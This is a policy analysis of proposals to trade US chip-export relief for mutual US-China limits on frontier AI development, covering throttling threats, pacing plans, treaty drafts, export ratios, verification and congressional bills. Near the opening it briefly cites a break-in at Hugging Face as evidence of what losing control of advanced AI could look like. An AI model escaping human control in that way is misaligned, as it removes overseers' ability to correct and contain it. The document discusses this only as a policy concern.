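The best answer is that talks can change what a government thinks is worth doing. Helen Toner, who runs a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, argues that one of the best ways to influence China is to show it honestly what American researchers are observing. Her example is the break-in at Hugging Face, which she calls the most visceral evidence so far of what losing control of advanced AI could look like. The Center for American Progress proposed opening the September talks with a technical briefing on the incident. In the bargaining example, a state that came to fear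 AGI would sign even without concessions.

Chinese views on AI risk show some sign of shifting. MacCarthy points to a report on frontier AI safety by a committee of the World Internet Conference, which has ties to China's internet regulator. The committee used much the same vocabulary and threat assessments as Western researchers, whereas censorship concerns used to dominate Chinese AI regulation. But the shared vocabulary can hide disagreement. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab notes that Chinese writers use "loss of control" in many senses. A government that worries mainly about systems saying forbidden things could sign a statement about human control without having in mind the danger Toner describes.

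Beijing also has reasons to distrust what Americans tell it in such talks. In July, Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, defended the dialogue as a way to learn about China's progress and weaknesses. She asked how Washington could otherwise "understand" Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported her remarks in the South China Morning Post, where Chinese officials could read them. A country that expects the other side to use the talks to gather intelligence will share little about its own laboratories and discount warnings about other laboratories.

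Persuasion also works better for some limits than for others. A government that fears an accidental nuclear war gains from keeping humans in charge of its own missiles, whatever its rival does. The same is true of protecting its power grid from AI-assisted hackers, and mostly true of keeping models that could help make biological weapons away from terrorists. Parallel action suits all of these. But a country that limits frontier training alone may lose its lead and still face the danger from the other country's models, so even a government that fully shared Amodei's fears could refuse to go first.

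On 8 September, Bessent ruled out an American pause, saying China would not join it. Governments that reason this way need commitments that bind each only if the other complies. Such commitments don't have to involve chips, since two countries that both want a limit can exchange one limit for another, as McGuire proposes. MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude even this kind of exchange from the dialogue.

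## Proposals to exchange chip access for limits on frontier AI

The detailed proposals for this exchange come from academics, advocates and company executives, not from either government. Very few would simply sell China chips in return for a cap on training. Some would threaten China with fewer chips, while others would make chips a benefit of joining an international regime, or keep all export controls in place and seek limits anyway.

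### Throttling as the thing to trade

In October 2026, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued for a threat. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had recently called for slower development. Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse a pacing deal if it means staying in second place permanently.

The United States and China would see an equal limit on the speed of AI development differently, because it would lengthen the American lead in calendar time. If Chinese models are eight months behind, as the US Commerce Department estimated for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and both countries agree to develop at half their present speed, the gap in capability would stay the same. But Chinese developers would need sixteen months instead of eight to reach the level American models had on the day of signing.

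At least one person in Beijing has drawn a similar lesson from the Cold War. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, recalls telling his counterpart that the United States and the Soviet Union took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build up nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

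Washington could meet the objection by letting China catch up, for example under a ceiling that both countries may develop up to. Goldstein and Salib would instead make refusing a deal worse for China. If refusal led to throttling, China would fall further behind by refusing than by signing, so a limit that only preserves the gap would become more attractive. Rhodium Group's estimates suggest that the pressure would be considerable, since strict controls would leave China much further behind in computing power in 2027 than regulated access would. Under the deal, summarized in the subtitle of Goldstein and Salib's essay, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, Washington would give up throttling and both countries would limit the pace of AI development.

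Beijing would have to believe that the United States will throttle Chinese AI development if it refuses a deal and won't if it signs one. It is harder to convince Beijing of the second. Many people in Washington want to cut off Chinese AI developers whatever Beijing does about safety, and a Chinese negotiator who expects them to get their way has no reason to make concessions for a reprieve. The existing controls add to the doubt, because the Biden administration imposed them to keep an American lead and never offered to lift them in return for a joint slowdown.

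Washington has also already carried out part of the threat. When the essay appeared, restricting rented computing abroad was one of the easiest threats to make. Six weeks later BIS required licences for such computing and asked Beijing for nothing in return. Washington can still threaten tighter limits on memory and chipmaking tools, but on rented computing it can now only offer to ease the rules as a concession.

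Throttling could also serve as the penalty for cheating. If inspectors found a forbidden training run, BIS could stop issuing licences within days, without an international court's approval. China has no equivalent control over American computing. It could respond to an American breach by resuming its own training or by restricting minerals, but restricting minerals would hurt carmakers who had nothing to do with the breach.

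### Slowing down within the lead

Amodei also wants limits, but would not offer chips in exchange. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed three steps. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, taking into account how difficult it is to verify compliance.

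Dario Amodei argues that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies hold over authoritarian regimes, in a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026). He fears that if American companies slowed by more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead, skip the safety work and perhaps gain military dominance.

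*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation under which a company might wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If each wait shortened the American lead by its full length, three or four waits would use up an eight-month lead. Yet Amodei hopes that slowing down would give alignment research "even an extra year or two", so the plan needs either a longer lead or Chinese participation.

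Export controls serve the first of these. A longer lead permits a longer American slowdown, and selling chips to China would shorten that lead. This is why Amodei wants Washington to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". The lead would also help enforce an agreement, because if China cheated, American companies could speed up again before Chinese developers had overtaken them.

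The United States may have more room to slow down than the length of its lead suggests. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill from and worse algorithms to steal. If half of Chinese progress depended on American work in this way, American companies could stop for sixteen months before an eight-month lead ran out. Nobody knows the true share, and it probably falls as Chinese laboratories improve. The group's plan for an international slowdown, *AI 2040: Plan A*, puts agreement between countries before serious domestic regulation, but Lifland and colleagues now think it may be better to start with domestic regulation.

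It is also unclear what the lead consists of. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that one country could have the best model for difficult mathematics while the other has AI working in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. A slowdown rule based on benchmark scores could lead American companies to end their slowdown over a Chinese advance with little military value, or could fail to detect one that mattered.

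*Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that Amodei would support a pause on frontier development if it were part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. This proposal gives Beijing no reason to join beyond the danger of the technology itself. A freeze today, with the chip controls still in place, would leave China close to the permanent second place that Goldstein and Salib expect it to refuse. Shultz says Amodei has no evidence for implying that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI. If they are concerned, the freeze has better prospects than the lack of other incentives suggests.

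Beall asks Beijing for less in his proposal for a "competition floor", which he wrote during the Beijing summit of May 2026 after meeting Communist Party advisers, heads of AI laboratories and national security strategists. The United States would compete without restraint above the floor and tighten its export controls, while the two governments would coordinate below it on the use of AI as a weapon and on AI that escapes control. He wanted the summit to produce one sentence acknowledging the shared risk, and each side to name an official with the power to build on it.

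Beall thinks the 2024 Geneva talks produced nothing because Washington had no leverage, and that it has leverage now because it controls inputs China needs. As evidence, he reports that every Chinese counterpart raised export controls, limits on remote computing and the blacklisting of companies, in that order, before asking to talk about managing risk. But chip controls didn't come up at the summit itself. The most likely explanation is that laboratories and advisers mind the controls more than Xi does.

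The leverage also has no obvious use in his proposal. He wants the controls to tighten whether or not Beijing agrees, and the coordination to continue however the rest of the relationship goes, so Washington would neither reward Beijing for agreeing nor punish it for refusing. The leverage could still help indirectly by making Chinese officials more eager to talk with Washington, but they might mainly want to talk about chips.

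### Chips as a benefit of membership

Older proposals would make chip access depend on rules that apply to any country. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) is named after Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. It proposed that states regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits of safe systems widely, and act together to stop outsiders from undercutting them. These states would use their control over chips and cloud computing to enforce the arrangement. O'Keefe was writing for a coalition led by the United States and its allies, when American export policy was expected to keep tightening.

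Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement under which a state could import the most advanced chips only if an international AI agency had certified its regulation of frontier developers. The initials in the title refer to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

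Domestic rules would come first. Companies would notify their government of large training runs, and later submit risk assessments, reports on how they use their data centres, and safety tests. An international agency would grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes. It would start with joint evaluations and begin trial inspections of data centres only in its fifth phase. Chip controls would develop in parallel, starting with a registry that gives each chip a unique number, followed by random audits and then security features in the chips themselves. Belfield cites a proposal to check how chips are used by sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen ones. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing else about the work.

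A company that broke the rules could not accumulate more advanced chips, and a country without certification could not import them. Belfield thinks these restrictions have better prospects than nuclear controls in one respect, because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 worldwide.

Beijing would find a standing rule easier to accept than a demand aimed at China. China would receive chips if it met a published test, as any other country would, and Washington couldn't easily add conditions later. But China would have to let an outside body judge its regulators. It would also have a weaker position than it has under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises it as one of five nuclear powers. Under a chip treaty, China would start among the countries seeking access, because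 American companies design the best chips.

Belfield puts agreements with adversaries last, after the allies have built a joint project to train frontier models, and warns that the institutions could take years or decades to build. Meanwhile, China's chip production weakens the incentive to seek certification. If Chinese factories can supply most of the chips Chinese developers need by the time the agency is ready to certify anyone, few of those developers will care about the certificate.

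Draft treaties to prevent superintelligence instead offer China limits that would also bind the United States. The most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the two countries. Members would ban research that leads towards superintelligence and training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the American diffusion rule. They would track chips and check how they are used. Members could take protective action against a dangerous project, using force as a last resort.

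The treaty would benefit China by stopping American laboratories from training more advanced models. Its limit is so low that hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of data centres could no longer train the models that justified them, which would remove much of the American advantage. China could keep using existing AI applications, which its AI policy is built around. The treaty would therefore do more than an equal speed limit to avoid locking China into second place, and it would need a smaller side payment or none. Easing chip restrictions would also be safest under this treaty, because inspectors would already be monitoring the chips. The United States would find it harder to accept. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist, and a US government that tells the public it must win the AI race would be giving up more than China.

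### Pegging exports to Chinese chips

The proposal best suited to gradual adjustment, AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), does not concern limits on AI. It was written for an administration already committed to selling chips and discusses how to do so without losing the American advantage in total computing power, which it estimates at roughly 10 to 1.

Under one proposal, Washington would allow exports only of chips no better than the best China can produce in commercial quantities, so a Chinese prototype alone wouldn't raise the limit. Washington would also cap the number of chips exported to keep American computing power at a chosen multiple of China's, perhaps 8 or 9 times. Representative Moolenaar has suggested a stricter version, in which sales would stop whenever American computing power fell below 10 times China's.

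Before 2022 the United States generally tried to stay a generation or two ahead of China. The Biden administration then aimed for the largest lead it could get. A peg to Chinese chips would return to a relative standard, which would rise automatically as those chips improved. It would also limit chip quality more strictly than current policy does. The H200 was well ahead of Huawei's best chip when Trump approved its sale to China, so a peg would have blocked it until Huawei could match it.

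The table shows how many chips a ratio would let through, with American computing power set at 100 to begin with.

| Situation | United States | China, before new exports | Exports allowed at 10 to 1 | At 9 to 1 | At 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's rough ratio | 100 | 10 | 0 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| US doubles, China grows slowly | 200 | 16 | 4 | 6.2 | 9 |
| US doubles, China grows fast | 200 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

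Washington could reward China by lowering the ratio in steps. It might start at 10 to 1, move to 9 to 1 when China declares its large data centres, and go to 8 to 1 after a year of inspections that find no violations. On today's figures, the two steps would increase Chinese computing power by a quarter. If China broke the limit, Washington would stop sales.

A ratio also partly addresses the chips China already has, because American computing power grows relative to them. After sales at 8 to 1, China would have 12.5 units for every 100 American units. If American computing power doubled every year and China added nothing, the ratio would return to 10 to 1 in about four months. If Chinese factories added 6 units a year, that would take about nine months. A limit that also stopped Americans from building data centres would prevent this growth, so the schedule works better with a cap on training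 runs than with a freeze on computing power.

The peg has two problems as a concession. In the table, each unit that China makes for itself reduces the permitted exports by one unit, so the reward disappears as Chinese production grows. The chips are also, by design, no better than ones China can already make. Chinese developers would still value them for their software and because Huawei can't make enough, but Beijing has told data centres to buy more than half their chips at home.

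China's chip output is also hard to estimate. In 2025 the Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips that year, while SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. Moolenaar wants the intelligence agencies to provide an annual estimate, but AI Frontiers warns that any error in it would affect a full year of orders. Inspections under an AI limit would help, since inspectors would have to count chips to enforce a training cap. But China would then have reason to hide chips, both to train models in secret and to qualify for more exports.

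### Would the chips go into the models being limited?

If Washington traded chip access for limits on frontier AI, it would be giving China the main ingredient of the technology it wants to limit. Tarun Chhabra, who led the American delegation to Geneva in 2024 and now works for Anthropic, told a Senate committee that chips and chipmaking tools were the "single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap. Chhabra (2025) was arguing against looser controls in general and did not discuss trading them for AI limits. Anthropic made the same case in May 2026, saying that America's task was largely to avoid squandering its advantage.

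Good verification would weaken this objection, but verification will be poor at first, so it would help to sell chips that are bad at frontier training. Nvidia's H20, for example, has about a seventh of the processing power of an H100 but more and faster memory, which suits it to inference.

The release of the H20, one such chip, failed to reassure critics. Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) reports that Matt Pottinger, an architect of the first Trump administration's China policy, and other influential figures called it "a strategic misstep" that endangered America's economic and military edge. Their concern has a technical basis, because inference also helps developers build better models. Developers now improve models by having them attempt many problems and learn from the results, and much of the computing in that process is inference.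 Distillation uses inference too, since the stronger model has to generate the outputs that the new one learns from.

Inference chips would be close to the worst chips to offer in exchange for a limit on automated AI research, because a laboratory that replaces its researchers with AI agents needs inference computing power to run them. They suit only a deal that caps the size of training runs, and even then they could undermine the cap. Beijing would also value them less than chips for research, because it prefers that Huawei supply the chips for everyday inference.

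### Chips that Washington can't take back

Chips delivered in exchange for limits on AI would keep working for years, even if the government that received them soon abandoned the limits. AI Frontiers gives the example of DeepSeek, which probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips it had imported before export rules tightened in 2023.

China's concession would also be irreversible, because its laboratories could not recover the lost time if they held back for eighteen months and the United States then abandoned the deal. Each side would therefore want the other to go first, so a workable deal has to ensure that neither can lose much at any moment.

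Leasing suits Washington best because a Chinese company would rent computing power in a data centre run by an American company, which could end the service at once. The operator could also meter the work, so a training cap would be easiest to check on leased computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security has reviewed licences for large-scale remote access case by case since November, and it could write the cap into licences that expire after a few months.

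The same features are drawbacks for Beijing, which would be running important research on machines that a rival could switch off and perhaps monitor. In 2025 it summoned Nvidia because the H20 chip might contain a way to track or disable it. Chinese companies rented a great deal of American computing power anyway, so they evidently accepted the risk, but the government may not accept it as part of a treaty. A compromise would be a data centre in a third country that both sides trusted, with a published list of reasons for cutting off service, though this would give that country considerable power over both of them.

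Staged delivery suits a sale because State A can stop delivering if it catches State B cheating. In the starting case of the bargaining example, State B loses 10 a year by accepting the limit and State A pays it 35. If A pays quarterly, each instalment is worth 8.75, while B gains 2.5 from a quarter of cheating. As long as A discovers the cheating before the next delivery, B loses more than it gains. If discovery takes a year, B collects all four instalments and also gains 10 from cheating, while A gets nothing for its 35. The interval between deliveries therefore has to be at least as long as A takes to discover cheating. Staging would give little protection for limits on automated research, which inspectors could hardly see.

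Delivering in instalments also gives Washington less leverage near the end, when few instalments are left to withhold. It could still withhold replacement chips, which data centres need to renew their equipment, as well as software support and repairs. If Washington delivered everything within two years in exchange for ten years of restraint, it would have nothing to withhold for the last eight.

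Another option is to check the location of exported chips. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to include security features, which might include periodic check-ins with a server to confirm where a chip is. Exporters would have to report evidence of diversion or tampering. Location checks would show that a chip had left its declared data centre, but they wouldn't retrieve it or show what it was computing. Disabling chips remotely would come closer to recalling them, and Beijing objected to that most.

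### Threats and self-reliance

Throttling chip access gives China a reason to replace American chips sooner, and each replacement weakens the next threat to restrict access. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a China Focus prize essay by University of Kansas student Charlie Andrade, makes a version of this argument. It borrows three conditions for successful economic pressure from the political scientist William Norris. The side applying pressure must need the trade less than its target does, the target must have no ready substitute, and the demand must be small enough for the target to meet, because no amount of economic pain will make a state give up an interest it considers vital.

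Andrade thinks American tariffs and export controls have met none of these conditions in the past decade, and that the controls made China more determined to be self-reliant. The Carnegie Endowment points out that China's self-reliance strategy long predates the controls on AI chips. Both can be right, because the government already wanted companies to use Chinese chips, but the companies preferred Nvidia's. The controls gave them a reason to go along with the government.

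Throttling chip supplies meets the condition about substitutes better than tariffs do. China can sell its goods elsewhere if Americans stop buying, but it can't replace Nvidia's chips or imported high-bandwidth memory at close to the scale it needs. This advantage will shrink as Chinese factories improve, so a threat to throttle supplies is more effective now than it would be in 2028. The rare-earth curbs of 2025 clearly showed that the two countries need each other, since Washington can hurt China's laboratories and Beijing can halt American production lines.

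A negotiator can change only the third condition. A demand that China permanently stay behind fails it, which is essentially Goldstein and Salib's objection, but a temporary cap that binds both countries might meet it. Andrade wants smaller steps in place before anyone discusses a grand bargain: a notification channel, shared ways to measure dangerous capabilities, and tests before release for self-improvement without human approval, help in designing weapons of mass destruction, and autonomous cyberattacks.

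Throttling could also provoke Beijing to act against Taiwan or the American AI effort. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that Beijing might do either if it thought American companies were nearing AGI, before their advantage became permanent. He writes that an overwhelming lead could look to China like "a closing window". Throttling would leave China less time to act. Giving Beijing a visible way to end the pressure reduces this danger, as does stating the terms before the controls take effect, which the November rule did not do.

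Washington could threaten tariffs instead, which would do less to encourage Chinese chipmaking and would not make AI leadership look out of reach. But Beijing cut off magnet exports in 2025 when Washington combined tariffs with a chip ban, and the United States has used tariffs in so many other disputes that China might not connect a new one with AI.

### Relief and the next demand

A country that gets chips in return for one promise may ask for better chips in return for the next. In August 2025, after Washington licensed the H20, RANE (2025) predicted that putting trade ahead of technology would embolden Beijing to seek looser controls on AI hardware. Bauerle Danzman (2026), in *A Strategy of Extraction*, recounts that Trump first wanted 20 per cent of Nvidia's and AMD's sales and accepted 15 per cent after talks with Huang. By December, the administration had loosened the controls by approving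 the much stronger H200.

The sequence fits the prediction, but the cause is different. Beijing had discouraged purchases of the H20 and isn't known to have demanded the H200. American sellers wanted a larger market, and nobody in government had decided in advance how far the relief would go.

A schedule agreed at the start would help with that. Suppose both governments had signed a text under which a year of clean inspections moves the ratio from 9:1 to 8:1. A Chinese request for 6:1 would then be a request to reopen the treaty, and Washington could ask for more restraint in return. The schedule wouldn't stop China from asking, but it would at least make the request visible, whereas a licensing decision by the Commerce Department can look routine.

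Tariff cuts avoid several of these problems because they don't add to Chinese computing power and Washington can restore the tariffs. Their drawback is their small value. Taking ten percentage points off the duty on the $30 billion of goods discussed at the September summit would save about $3 billion a year, and American importers would keep part of that. By comparison, Chinese companies had more than $16 billion of H20 orders pending when Washington blocked the chip in 2025. To match what chips are worth to Chinese developers, Washington would need to cut duties on a far larger share of Chinese exports, including goods that compete with those of American companies outside the AI industry.

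A government can also impose a tariff in order to trade it away later. Washington imposed the fentanyl tariff in February 2025 and halved it that October in exchange for Chinese concessions. If Beijing expected AI talks to work the same way, it could introduce new mineral controls beforehand, and both sides would arrive with new measures to trade away. A deal that gave credit only for lifting measures in force before the talks began would remove this incentive, provided the two governments could agree on the date.

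## Whether Washington and Beijing could carry such a bargain at home

Instalments and export ratios help only if both governments can carry out what they sign. Congress will probably soon pass a law that removes the president's power to make some of the possible concessions, and Xi faces a Communist Party congress in 2027.

### A deal that has to pass twice

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes this kind of problem as a two-level game. A leader bargains with a foreign government and also with the legislators, ministries, companies and voters at home who could wreck the deal. The leader's win-set is the set of agreements that these domestic groups would accept. A deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

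His opening case is the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies and President Carter promised to let American oil prices rise to the world level. In each country some officials already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding, but they were losing the argument at home. The foreign demand, and what the other countries offered in return, let them win it. An AI deal could work the same way. Americans who favour a slowdown keep hearing that China won't slow down, and a Chinese commitment would give them a reply.

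A small win-set can also help in the negotiation, because a president who can truthfully blame Congress gets better terms. In the starting case of the bargaining example, A makes concessions worth 35. If Congress won't tolerate more than 20, Nash's rule sets the concessions at 20, the closest A can get to 35, and A gains 40 instead of 25. But if party leaders in Beijing needed at least 30 to defend the limits, no deal would satisfy both capitals, even though signing would still be worth 50 to the two countries together.

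Putnam also distinguishes a government that breaks its word because it benefits by cheating from one that can't keep its word because people at home won't let it. Carter's failure to get SALT II through the Senate was the second kind. Beijing therefore has to judge both whether a president is sincere about chip relief and whether Congress will allow it.

According to Putnam, dictators can deliver on a deal more easily than democratic leaders, but they can't claim as credibly that domestic opinion forbids a concession.

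### What a president can do alone

A president can loosen most chip controls without asking Congress. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* describes the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the main legal basis for American controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. The act lets the executive branch decide which exports need a licence and who gets one, and it exempts these decisions from public comment and most court review. So the Trump administration could block the H20 chip in April 2025 and allow it again in July with no vote and little risk of a lawsuit.

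The law restricts the government more when it tries to raise money from exports. The 2018 act forbids the Commerce Department to charge a fee for a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exporters because it was based on the value of their cargo and didn't match the services they used. The government's 15 per cent share of Nvidia's and AMD's Chinese revenue looks much like that charge. The administration could reply that the companies agreed to pay, and companies that want licences are unlikely to sue. The 25 per cent tariff on the H200 is formally an import duty, although those chips were imported only to be re-exported.

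Trading chips for AI limits would avoid this trouble, since Washington would receive a promise from Beijing and no money from Nvidia.

The limits on American developers are a much bigger legal problem. No federal statute gives the president clear power to cap the size of a training run or to slow automated AI research inside an American company. The June order against Anthropic relied on export law, which covers giving a model to foreigners but not training one in the United States. President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to make developers report large training runs, but his order did not limit their size, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A president could ask companies for voluntary promises, but these would leave out any company that refused, and Beijing would have no reason to trust them. A binding mutual limit would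 almost certainly need an act of Congress or a treaty, which requires the votes of 67 senators.

So a president can offer the American concession on his own signature but needs Congress for the American half of the limit.

### What Congress is about to lock

Congress is now taking back part of the president's discretion over chips. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. He had not signalled support for the three bills before, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed and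 that they could release the text within days.

| Bill | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on a president's power to offer relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to review other advanced chip licences | Set to join the defence bill | Removes the best chips and makes every other offer slower and more public |
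| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for AI chips sent abroad | Set to join the defence bill | Leaves it intact, but makes the chips less welcome in Beijing |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking tools, with 150 days for allies to align their rules | Set to join the defence bill | Makes relief on tools much harder |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let BIS require licences for using controlled chips over the internet | Passed the House in January; the OVERWATCH text also covers remote access | Adds a control that a president could later relax |

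Six senators, led by the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) in April. The bill would require the Commerce Department to refuse every licence for chips with a processing performance rating of 21,000 or more. That covers Nvidia's Blackwell chips but not the H200 from the generation before, which is rated at about 16,000. For chips that came to market after January 2026, the threshold would be only 4,800, so Nvidia couldn't design a new chip for China just under the limit, as it did after 2022.

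At least 30 days before approving the sale of a chip like the H200, Commerce would send Congress the proposed licence, the buyer's name and a set of certifications. One of these, that the sale won't harm the American advantage over China in total installed computing power, would complicate any trade of chips for limits. A sale too small to affect that advantage would matter little to Beijing, and one large enough to secure a serious limit would be hard to certify honestly. For instance, lowering a compute ratio from 10:1 to 8:1 as a reward for Chinese restraint reduces the advantage by definition. Officials could argue that verified limits on Chinese training more than make up for the reduction, but the certification covers only the amount of computing power, not what the computers are allowed to train.

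The April text would also cancel existing licences and freeze new ones until 14 days after the administration sends Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The strategy would have to include an assessment of whether China would cut back its own chipmaking if Chinese companies could buy American chips.

The review is weaker than it sounds because the president could veto Congress's decision. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* explains that Congress could block a licence by passing a joint resolution of disapproval. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses. FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that supports the bill, compares the review to the process that Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. By 2025, Congress had never stopped an arms sale with such a resolution.

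Publicity may be a bigger obstacle to a bargain than a vote in Congress. President Kennedy helped to end the Cuban Missile Crisis by secretly promising to remove American missiles from Turkey, so he did not have to defend the trade at home. Kissinger ran into trouble when Senator Jackson publicised Moscow's private assurances on emigration. If the Commerce Department has to send Congress each licence and its conditions a month in advance, a president can't secretly trade a few hundred thousand chips to China for a cap on AI training.

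The Remote Access Security Act would have the opposite effect, because a president could later offer to lift any new controls it made possible. BIS did not treat cloud computing services as exports when the House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The November rule covered rented computing indirectly, through licences for the chips that go into foreign data centres. The bill would amend the 2018 act to cover remote access, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). With that direct authority, BIS could also control a Chinese company's use of machines in the United States. Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced a matching Senate bill in December 2025, according to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick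 and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025).

The Chip Security Act could help to verify a limit. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reviews the version that a House committee passed in March, which would give Commerce a year to require a security mechanism, with periodic on-site audits as one option. Rehman, who admits to having no legal experience, sensibly argues that inspectors should arrive at random or at short notice, because a company that knows the date can move the chips. Beijing has objected to tracking features in American chips before, so the same provision would also make the chips less valuable to it as a concession.

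The MATCH Act also depends on other governments. Negotiators softened it so that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, would need American permission to service restricted tools in China rather than be banned outright from doing so. The Dutch government still thinks the bill goes too far and would hurt European industry, according to *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026). The bill would also worsen the problem Chung raised, that allies have less reason to keep restrictions Washington might bargain away.

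The White House may still be able to stop the package. In 2025 it backed Nvidia's successful effort to strip a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence bill. Senator Jim Banks complained at the December hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against him. This year the administration had taken no public position by July, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item reposted by Banks's office, and senators had by then cut the Blackwell ban from two years to 18 months. Trump could veto the bill, but when he vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, Congress overrode him within days.

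### Who in Washington would support the trade

Lawfare describes the fight over OVERWATCH as one between Congress and the president over who controls export policy, and between security hawks and commercial interests. Trading chips for limits on AI would add another division, because people who agree about chips often disagree about limits.

| Who | Sell China better chips? | Limit frontier AI? |
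|---|---|---|
| Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser | No, and the controls shouldn't be negotiable | Possibly, by mutual agreement |
| Scott and Banks | No | No, the United States has to win |
| Warren | No | Yes |
| Amodei | No | Yes, within the American lead |
| Huang | Yes | Sees no need |
| David Sacks, adviser to Trump | Yes, older chips | No |

Hardly anyone with power in Washington would answer yes to both questions, which is what the trade requires.

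Sullivan's position was the usual American one before the tariff talks of 2025. On this view, if the controls exist to keep advanced AI from the Chinese military, trading them away makes as little sense as trading away a missile defence. His view is still close to the consensus in Congress.

Scott opened the 3 December hearing by saying that the door to China "must be slammed shut" and that neither losing the AI race nor sitting it out was an option. Warren agreed with him about chips but added, "We need to rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence," and promised to fight for that in the next Congress (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The bipartisan majority behind the chip bills would probably split if Congress had to vote on limits for American laboratories. Scott would probably oppose the limits. Warren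 could support them, but she might vote no if they came with chips for China.

Campaigners for AI safety are in a similar position. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, celebrated the inclusion of the three bills in the Senate's defence package as a major step forward, according to Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*. Amodei has compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. These people most want China to accept limits, yet they are helping to remove the most valuable thing Washington could offer in exchange. Their position is consistent, because they think either that the chips would do more harm than the limits would do good, or that the controls make a slowdown feasible.

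Chipmakers have the reverse problem. Nvidia would welcome the Chinese sales but has no reason to want a cap on training, which would reduce demand for its products everywhere, above all in the United States, where its biggest customers are. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the senators that the world's AI infrastructure should be built on American technology and that America should get the most advanced chips first. Both principles are hard to reconcile with a deal that slows the building of that infrastructure. Nvidia is also a much weaker ally for any president than it was a year ago, because Huang now has to explain how smuggled chips got to China. Feith told the same committee in June that the bills were a chance to "assert Congress's role", and the Nvidia affair has strengthened that argument.

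Sacks and others say that rules to pace AI development are regulatory capture, meaning that large companies write rules that suit them and that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. This is partly plausible, since Anthropic and OpenAI could afford auditors and waiting periods that a start-up couldn't. It is less plausible for a cap on only the largest training runs, because few companies other than the leaders could reach it. If the rules were part of a bargain with China, critics would add that American companies were asking a foreign government to help hold back their competitors.

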